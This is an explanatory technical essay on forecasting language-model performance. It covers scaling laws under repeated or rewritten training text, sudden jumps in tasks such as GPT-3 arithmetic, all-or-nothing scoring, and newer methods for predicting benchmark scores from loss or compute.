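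The newest measurements put the useful number of passes much lower than the 2023 law does. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with one trained on the same text once and another trained on an equal amount of new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 law, this takes about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, an outcome the 2023 law can't represent.

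When the amount of text is fixed, the best number of training passes over it also depends on model size. With a billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition is close to a power law in the number of repeats multiplied by parameters per unique token. If a developer always makes four passes over the data, at 20 training tokens per parameter, repetition adds about 0.012 bits per byte of text at every scale. Because the reducible loss shrinks as models grow, this constant penalty makes up a growing share of it.

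For the trillion-parameter model with ten passes, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of about 0.1 bits per byte. That is more than twice the reducible loss the model would have with D′, and it would leave the model worse than one trained on a single pass over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues' law instead predicts that repetition recovers most of the performance lost to scarce text. Neither law has been tested anywhere near that scale. Chai and Xiong's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters, and the 0.5% penalty that Muennighoff and colleagues measured at 8.7 billion parameters is probably smaller than Chai and Xiong's formula would give.

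The penalty for repetition also depends on how developers train the model. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% by greatly increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. Chai and Xiong found that replaying each portion of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. A forecast based on a badly chosen schedule or ordinary weight decay will underestimate what a developer who handles repetition well can achieve.

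*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a different formula that accounts for overfitting. It also corrects the Chinchilla formula's behaviour when text is very scarce. The Chinchilla formula's predicted loss grows without limit as the amount of text shrinks, whereas Bryant's levels off at the finite loss of a model that has learnt nothing. Bryant's formula gave the most accurate extrapolations on all five published sets of language-model runs in the comparison.

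### Rewritten text and the supply of new text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a document, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, instead of training on the same text repeatedly. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests this with only 5 billion tokens of human text. A model with 3 billion parameters got worse after three passes over the originals. Mixing in rewrites gave a lower loss at every compute budget, even though the rewriting model was the same size and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens.

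They also tested rewrites where human text was plentiful, using a scaling law in which the loss floor depends on the share of rewritten text. They used runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the loss of a 22-billion-parameter model trained with 33 times as much compute, and the prediction was within 1.1%. That model's average loss was 0.983 bits per byte with 32% rewrites, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on human text alone. A forecaster who had fitted the floor to human text would have predicted too high a loss.

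Much of this gain came from code, where loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The rewriting model had trained on a lot of code, and the human text in the experiment contained little. On one standard collection of English web pages, the loss hardly changed (0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them). Rewriting can add what the rewriting model has already learnt, but this result is weak evidence that it lowers the loss floor for ordinary prose.

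Forecasts of when human text will run out have a poor record so far. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that high-quality English text would be exhausted by 2024, the year Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The worry remains, and Chai and Xiong, Lovelace and colleagues, and Roberts and colleagues all start from the observation that training compute is growing faster than the supply of good text.

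A rough calculation suggests that the supply of text need not have tightly limited training by early 2025. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, requires about 39 trillion tokens, or fewer than three passes over a collection the size of Llama 3's. Four passes would provide enough tokens for about 10²⁷ FLOP. But at 200 tokens per parameter, still far fewer than Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same compute as Grok-3's would require about eight passes.

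Outsiders can't tell whether a shortage of text has already slowed the fall in loss. They would need the losses of successive leading models on the same text, and how much of the training data was new, repeated or rewritten, but the companies that train those models generally don't publish these figures. The experiments on small models show that scarce text can make loss fall more slowly than a power law predicts, and that a forecast which ignores this will be too optimistic, but they don't show that this has happened in the largest models.

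## Sudden jumps on arithmetic and other tasks

A forecaster who has correctly predicted a model's loss still has to convert it into a test score, and the simplest method assumes that scores change linearly with loss. On some tasks this assumption is badly wrong, because scores stay near zero, or near the level of guessing, across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply, even though loss falls smoothly throughout.

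### Arithmetic and scrambled words in GPT-3

The best-known examples come from the eight GPT-3 models behind Finnveden's projection. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested each model on 2,000 random problems for each kind of arithmetic and gave no credit for partly correct answers. OpenAI also distorted 10,000 common words, for example by putting a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and asked the models to recover the originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included solved examples.

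| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 6.6 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 11.0 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 0.44 |

Going from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters raised the score on two-digit addition from 12% to 56%. Kaplan's law for model size predicts that the same step lowers loss by only about 5%. OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text, so memorisation doesn't explain the jump on that task. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, so the models seem to have been attempting the calculation.

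Low scores in smaller models were a poor guide to which tasks would improve suddenly. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored below 1% on both three-digit addition and reversing words. The largest model solved 80% of the additions but still could not reverse words. Other word tasks showed no jump. For example, scores on words whose letters had been rotated rose steadily from 5% to 38%.

### Lines fitted before and during the climb

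The next table gives predictions of the largest model's score from the scores of smaller models, using two straight lines in the logarithm of training compute. One line is the best fit to the six smallest models, and the other passes through the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Task | Forecast from the six smallest | Forecast from 6.7 and 13 billion | Actual score at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
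| Two-digit addition | 18% | 229% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 1.5% | 38% | 80% |
| Removing inserted symbols | 19% | 92% | 67% |

The lines fitted before the climb give scores that are 48 to 82 points too low. On the symbol task, the line fitted during the climb is 25 points too high because it extends the steepest part of the curve. On two-digit addition, the line fitted during the climb gives an impossible score. But scores on three-digit addition had only begun to climb at 13 billion parameters, so even the line fitted during the climb is 42 points too low. A forecaster can't tell from the known scores alone how much of the climb remains.

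### A wider collection of jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The table lists several abilities and the smallest model in which the paper reported each one.

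| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Choosing true answers over common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
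| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A forecaster who extended GPT-3's flat curve on WiC would have been too pessimistic. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one solved example, and OpenAI suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google later got well above chance with PaLM, which had the same basic design but used eight times as much compute.

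The compute at which an ability appears can also change with training methods. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, GPT-3 and the largest version of Google's LaMDA scored close to chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance with slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. A forecast that assumes fixed methods can therefore predict that a jump will come later than it does, even if its threshold is right for the older models.

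Many tasks do not jump. Two of the researchers classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye and listed 58 as improving smoothly. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task jump, and arithmetic tasks jumped less often than expected from the GPT-3 results.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer is several tokens long and gets credit only when all of them are right, a gradual improvement on each token turns into a sudden improvement in the score.

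Take an answer of ten tokens, and suppose that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. The loss on each token is −ln p, here called ℓ, so for an answer of k tokens:

$$P(\text{fully correct}) = p^{k} = e^{-k\ell}$$

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
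| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by 19 points, while the score rises by 79 points. At 60% accuracy per token, the score would be only 0.6%, which usually looks like zero on a test of 100 questions. If the loss on the answer follows a power law in compute, the score plotted against compute forms an S-shaped curve with a long flat start, which is longer for longer answers.

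A large enough test can reveal progress where the accuracy curve looks flat. GPT-3's smallest model solved 3 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 18. A test with 100 problems would probably have missed this sixfold improvement.

Still, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to fully explain GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition. If the score is the probability of a fully correct answer, its negative logarithm is the model's total loss on that answer. This implied loss fell from 6.5 for the smallest model to 4.7 for the one with 6.7 billion parameters, which used 53 times as much compute. It then fell to 2.5 for the next model, which used only 1.9 times as much compute as the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and to 0.2 for the largest. A power law through the first two losses predicts a score of about 3% for the largest model, which scored 80%. The calculation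 is rough, because a model that always gives its most likely answer adds another all-or-nothing step, but it suggests that the underlying skill also improved abruptly.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers and found it fell even among small models whose scores were close to chance. This supports Schaeffer's argument. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the scores jumped. They then rescored three written-answer tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

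Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied more systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved copies during training, and plotted each copy's scores on 12 tests against its loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. This supports the assumption that Finnveden called crucial, at least for models with the same training text, tokenization and architecture.

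On eight of the tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, scores rose from the start and improved almost linearly as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on those four tests, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

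Smoother scoring did not remove the threshold on MMLU or C-Eval. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed at chance until loss fell to the same level. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but this was misleading because a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident. A model that puts 70% on a randomly chosen option and 10% on each of the other three gets an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better, while one that puts 25% on every option gets 0.75 without being any more accurate. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until loss reached the threshold.

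The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, tokenized the same way. Even within one model family, a loss threshold gives only a rough compute threshold. On a curve like the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2.15 takes more than four times as much compute.

Some tasks may be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Harder versions of the task need more layers. This threshold is real, but the task is artificial, and the jumps on MMLU or arithmetic may have a different cause.

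The dispute is partly about the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether the term should still apply to an ability that improves smoothly under a finer measure, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. A forecaster doesn't need to settle the definition, because a benchmark that counts only fully correct answers will jump either way. But the choice of forecasting method depends on what causes the jump. If scoring causes it, the forecaster can predict accuracy per token and then convert that to a benchmark score, but this won't help if the skill itself appears abruptly.

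### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests have one-step answers, so errors can't build up over many tokens. But the score depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options as well as the right one, a problem Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examine in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

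Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a four-option question. It chooses correctly if it assigns 0.2 to each wrong option, but wrongly if it assigns 0.5 to one of them. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

Researchers measured the effect in five model families by calculating, for each question, how closely various measures of performance correlated with training compute. On the harder ARC questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, the share of questions above that threshold fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. The measures ranked in the same order on most of the other benchmarks.

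The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models improve, perhaps because better models put more probability on all plausible answers. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together up to a certain model size, then diverged as scores rose.

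This also weakens Du's reply a little. According to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, both smooth measures Du used depend on the wrong options, so a threshold could appear in them even if the raw probability of the right answer rises smoothly. RACE, a reading test with the same format as MMLU, had no threshold in Du's experiments, so the format alone can't be the cause. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU's greater difficulty explains the difference.

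Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can make a right answer wrong or change nothing, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one, so these shifts don't simply cancel. A forecaster could try to predict the probability of every option on every question, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such forecasts would work.

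### Does a task's recent progress predict its next step?

If some tasks were easy and others hard, the ones that had improved fastest should keep improving fastest. The 2022 post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested this with published scores. It compared each task's improvement from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter model with its improvement from there to 280 billion. The correlation was about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU. Improvement within the Gopher family also did not predict improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, improvement from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in improvement from 62 to 540 billion. Converting the Gopher percentages to log odds, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, did not change the result.

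Readers objected that each comparison rested on very few models. One argued that 62 tasks measured on a single pair of models amount to a sample of one. The models were also far apart in size. Gopher's compute grew 43-fold between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 100% over a smaller range. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Gopher still scored at about chance level, so its gains over smaller models were mostly noise.

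The author replied that noise alone should give a negative correlation. If a model does unusually well on a task by luck, its improvement looks too large and the next model's looks too small. Let s be a task's true improvement at each step, the same for both steps, and let the noise in each score have variance σ². Then:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{first gain},\ \text{second gain}) = \text{Var}(s) - \sigma^2$$

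A correlation of zero means the real differences between tasks are about as large as the noise. On a 100-question test, the choice of questions alone can add 4 or 5 points of noise, so it is quite possible for the two to be similar in size. But the author thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time.

Another explanation is that performance on each task may follow an S-shaped curve. A task that has just improved sharply may have little room left to improve, and one that has been flat may be about to improve. Both cases lower the correlation, while tasks that improve during both steps raise it. Several readers made versions of this argument, which fits the GPT-3 results well. The analysis is good evidence against extrapolating a single task from two or three widely spaced models, but it doesn't rule out better forecasts from more closely spaced models.

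### Why averages look smoother

If 50 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different amount of compute, and ten of them jump during every tenfold increase, their average score rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase. A straight line then predicts the average perfectly, but it fails for any single task that is about to jump or has just jumped.

Suppose 20 of the 50 tasks have jumped so far, ten of them during the latest tenfold increase. Extending a straight line through each task's last two scores gives a forecast of 200% for those ten, 100% for the ten that jumped earlier and 0% for the other 30. The average forecast is 60%, which is correct because the forecasts that are too high offset the ones that are too low. A sensible forecaster would cap each forecast at 100%, but that would lower the average to 40%, which is 20 points too low, so it is safer to extrapolate the average directly.

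Averaging across tasks smooths out the jumps only if they happen at different points. Related tasks often improve together, as Du's four tests did at the same loss, and averaging those would leave the jump in place. GPT-3's average over all ten arithmetic tasks rose from under 20% at 13 billion parameters to 50% at 175 billion.

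## Forty-six tasks tested for a straight line, and methods that do better

Average performance across tasks should be easier to forecast because averaging hides the jumps in individual tasks. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested this on 104 models they trained themselves, and their forecast of the average was very accurate. But when three other researchers examined the same results task by task, they found that fewer than half of the tasks followed the kind of curve the forecast assumed.

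### An accurate forecast of an average

The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on one of three collections of text: C4 and RefinedWeb, which consist of web pages, or RedPajama, which also contains code, books and scientific papers. Gadre and colleagues measured every model's loss on C4 text it had not seen, and related it to the average error on a set of tasks:

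$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, and ε is roughly the share it would get wrong by guessing. The fit determines ε, k and γ. The error forms a straight line when plotted against e^(−γL) instead of L. This differs from a straight line in the logarithm of reducible loss, because the error levels off when loss reaches its floor.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 20 times as much compute as all six combined. The next table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate, using figures from the version of the paper published in 2025.

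| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA | ARC Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 8% | 14% | 5% | 26% |
| C4 | 0.14% | 17% | 15% | 29% | 80% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 2% | 17% | 26% | 82% |

If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, a forecast of its error rate that is off by 80% is off by 32 percentage points. Forecasts for single tasks were therefore often useless, even where the forecast for the average across tasks was nearly perfect.

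The forecast of the average was also less reliable than its 0.05% error suggests. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the error to 10.6%. That model had used 1/24 of the target's compute, while the largest remaining one had used about 1/280. The forecast of loss was still within 0.7% over this longer extrapolation, so the error came mainly from predicting the score from the loss.

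The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 from a collection of 46, keeping only those on which a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. The average over all 46 was still predictable to within 3%, but this result is weaker than it sounds because scores that hardly change are easy to forecast, and the models still scored close to chance on some of the extra tasks, such as MMLU.

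### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted each of the 46 tasks separately. After they transformed the loss as in Gadre's formula, only 18 tasks (39%) improved along a straight line. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns. The examples of inverse and breakthrough scaling below come from other experiments.

| Pattern | Scores as loss falls | Example | Error of a straight-line forecast |
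|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rise along the line | HellaSwag | Small, if the known models show the slope clearly |
| Breakthrough | Stay flat, climb steeply, then level off | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Too low before the climb, too high near its end |
| Inverse | Get worse | TruthfulQA, where larger GPT-3 models repeated more falsehoods | Too high if the forecaster expects the usual improvement |
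| Nonmonotonic | Change direction | CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions | Too high after a peak, too low after a trough |
| Noisy | Improve on average, with wide scatter | MMLU, in some experiments | Equally likely to be too high or too low |
| Trendless | Show no pattern | BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, over a narrow range of losses | No consistent direction, but too low if the narrow range hides an improvement |

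CommonsenseQA was one of Gadre's 17 tasks, so beating chance by 10 points did not guarantee a steady trend. Gadre's forecasts had their largest errors on HellaSwag, even though its curve looks smooth when all the models are plotted. The smallest models barely beat guessing on it, so their scores give little indication of how steep the line will be.

Tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable. Breakthrough tasks, for example, fit a sigmoid. The 39% figure also depends on the models tested. Most of Gadre's models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and tasks that looked flat or noisy at that size might show a clear trend in larger ones. Lourie and colleagues present the result as a fact about current practice that better methods could change.

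### Which text the loss is measured on

A forecaster who compares models trained on different text has to measure their losses on the same text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss, so RedPajama seemed the better training text for this task. When they measured loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, C4 seemed better.

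Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores. A likely explanation is that C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly even if it handles English well. At any given loss on code, the C4 model is therefore better at English. The effect is milder on HellaSwag, where the two groups of models fall on a single curve when loss is measured on C4 and on separate curves when it is measured on code.

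The bias can also go the other way. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 but no corresponding advantage on the tasks. A curve fitted to models trained on other text would have overestimated the C4 models' task scores.

### The same task in two studies

Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models on many collections of text. Lourie and colleagues compared the two projects by measuring the C4 loss of 200 saved DataDecide models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that three of the ten tasks behaved differently.

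CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. Gadre's software offered fewer answer options per question, and the projects also used different prompts and model designs, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. MMLU scores improved in both, but the amount of noise differed greatly. BoolQ scores had no visible trend in DataDecide, probably because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range, and the trend was easier to see.

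A task can look irregular for a simple reason, such as an error in its answer key. The software that Gadre's group used for at least some of its experiments contained wrong answers for SIQA, a test of social common sense, so Lourie and colleagues excluded that task from their analysis. A forecaster who had only the scores might have mistaken the error for a strange property of language models.

### Why loss and skill can separate

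Most of the tokens in the average loss have nothing to do with any particular test, so a model could learn arithmetic without any visible change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to an arithmetic answer. If the probability a model gives to each correct digit rises from 37% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls from 1.0 to about 0.1, but its average loss falls by only 0.00009. The Delphi team's forecast, one of the most accurate on record, missed the loss by about 40 times that amount.

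A model can also lower its loss without getting better at mathematics, for example by learning the style of internet forums or the names of minor celebrities. Weak models improve at almost every task together because they are still learning the grammar and common facts that every task needs. Later, more of the reduction in loss may come from rare details that matter only for certain kinds of text. A line fitted to the weak models would then overestimate performance on a task that depends on other details.

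Text can have a high loss without being intellectually difficult. The next token in a mathematics textbook is often easier to predict than one in a stranger's blog, because the textbook follows from what came before and uses conventional wording. A developer who adds mathematics to the training text can therefore greatly improve a model's mathematics while its loss on ordinary web pages stays the same or rises slightly. A forecast of the model's mathematical ability based on web-page loss would then be too low. This is common, since developers choose their training text with particular abilities in mind.

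### When equal loss does mean equal skill

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the conditions under which the link between loss and skill holds. They compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one feature at a time. For each group of models, they plotted the loss on general text, L_x, against the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, L_y, and fitted this curve:

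$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

E_x and E_y are the floors of the two losses, and K and κ are fitted numbers. If two groups of models lie on the same curve, models with the same loss on general text will have about the same loss on the benchmark answers, whichever group they come from.

Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from the same collection moved it slightly. Model size, the optimiser's settings and the length of text a model could read at once made little or no difference. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually made only a small difference. More surprisingly, so did replacing the transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Du and colleagues had already found that models of different sizes got equal scores at equal loss when they shared the same training text, tokenizer and design.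 These experiments suggest that, of the three, only the text really has to stay the same.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues named this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). It may still hold after some changes to the training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and models of all sizes fell on a single curve relating loss to average accuracy on five tasks.

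Mayilvahanan's group measured skill as loss on the correct answer, not as the percentage of questions answered correctly. One of their Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly along the curve. Keeping the training text fixed removes one reason for a forecast to fail, but the forecaster still has to convert loss on an answer into a score. The models the group trained themselves also had only about 420 million parameters.

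### Measuring loss on the answers

Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, using loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of general loss. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained small models with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and fitted a line from training compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy. The forecast covered about four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

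Meta extrapolated the sigmoid over a shorter range. It fitted the curve to the small models and the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training that model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/45 of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter model. The Llama 2 models had a different text mixture and tokenizer, which could have made the fit worse but evidently didn't. ARC Challenge scores were also easy to predict by 2024, because the best models were already close to the ceiling.

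Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the same two steps for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, which took about 1% of a target model's compute. The forecasts came within about 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. On ARC Challenge, where Meta's forecast had been very accurate, theirs were 10 to 11 points too low. Some of the difference may be because Bhagia's group, unlike Meta, had no larger, older models to help place the upper part of the curve.

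Loss on the correct answer still doesn't measure how much probability the model gives the wrong ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries other measures of a model's predictions, such as how often the right token is among its three most likely. The paper extrapolates the scores of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, over a roughly 18-fold increase in compute during its training. On ARC Challenge, the typical error was 2 points with these measures, 7 with a sigmoid in loss and 13 with an exponential like Gadre's. On the easier questions from the same benchmark, however, the exponential was off by only 0.1 points and the new measures by 4.9.

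### Forecasting scores without loss

Apple's researchers left loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula directly from training compute C to accuracy Q, keeping 20 training tokens per parameter:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Krajewski and colleagues fit A and α separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they rescale Q so that guessing counts as 0. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. They chose it because it fitted the data and offer no theory for it, but all-or-nothing scoring would produce the same curve if the loss on the answer followed a power law without a floor.

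They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's word problems. Caballero's more flexible curve with a bend averaged an error of 2.5 points when applied to accuracy in the same way. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 for a two-step method with a straight line and 4.7 for one with a sigmoid.

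Krajewski and colleagues blame errors in the first step, which the second step can magnify. But their two-step curves also fitted the small runs less well, with typical errors of 1.7 to 2.3 points compared with 1.1 for the direct formula, so some of the difference existed before any extrapolation. The question is still open because Bhagia's group, which extrapolated further and used different formulas, found that two steps work better than one.

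A 6.7-fold increase is too small to show which curve is right. The next table uses the hypothetical benchmark from the opening section, where guessing scores 0% and two models score 40% and 60%, the second with 100 times the compute of the first. Every curve passes through both scores, and the columns show each curve's predictions for models with more compute than the second.

| Curve | 6.7 times the compute | 100 times | 10,000 times |
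|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the logarithm of reducible loss | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| Sigmoid in the logarithm of reducible loss | 68% | 77% | 88% |
| Direct power law | 67% | 75% | 85% |
| Gadre's exponential | 66% | 73% | 81% |
| Straight line in total loss | 65% | 70% | 75% |

When extrapolated as far as Krajewski and colleagues tested, the five forecasts differ by 3 points, hardly more than their average error, but at 10,000 times the compute they differ by 25 points.

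The direct formula has other limits. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing because those scores were too noisy. The formula therefore can't forecast a task that the small models haven't begun to learn. It also rises towards 100%, so its forecasts are too high for a benchmark with faulty questions unless the forecaster adds a ceiling. Like loss-based methods, it depends on the training text: when Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

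*Hinted Scaling Laws* makes questions easier for tasks on which small models score almost nothing. The researchers gave each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and varied the amount of help. Even small models then earned some points. Scores rose smoothly with both help and compute, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and set the help to zero to forecast the score on the original test.

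Researchers used hints to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP Delphi model from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, and came within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after models of up to 10²² FLOP were added. Across several model families and three difficult benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The advantage would probably be smaller on easier tasks, because the researchers had picked families in which some models scored zero and others didn't, and ordinary curves do badly on those. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every question.

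### A predictor that learns from earlier runs

All these formulas assume a particular shape for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained on records of 144 earlier training runs. The runs covered models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text, and the records include each run's scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a model's future scores from that model's scores so far and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

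The researchers gave the network the first 20% of each test run and had it forecast the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid that converts average loss to score. They gave the sigmoid the true future loss at every point, so all of its error came from the last step, converting loss to score.

But the sigmoid's shape may not explain all of the error. The researchers fitted one sigmoid per task to runs on 24 different collections of text, and Mayilvahanan's results suggest that these runs shouldn't share a curve. Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer were trained on other text, and the sigmoid's error on them was about four times its error on repeats of the fitted runs with new random starting values. On the easier ARC questions, the sigmoid was too high for a model with 150 million parameters and too low for one with a billion.

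NeuNeu's advantage came mostly from the past scores. A version given no losses or probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement over the sigmoid. Adding the average loss to the past scores didn't help, while adding the probabilities of individual tokens provided the remaining 10%. This supports the argument that averaging discards useful information. But it also suggests that past scores contain most of what a forecaster needs for a run already under way.

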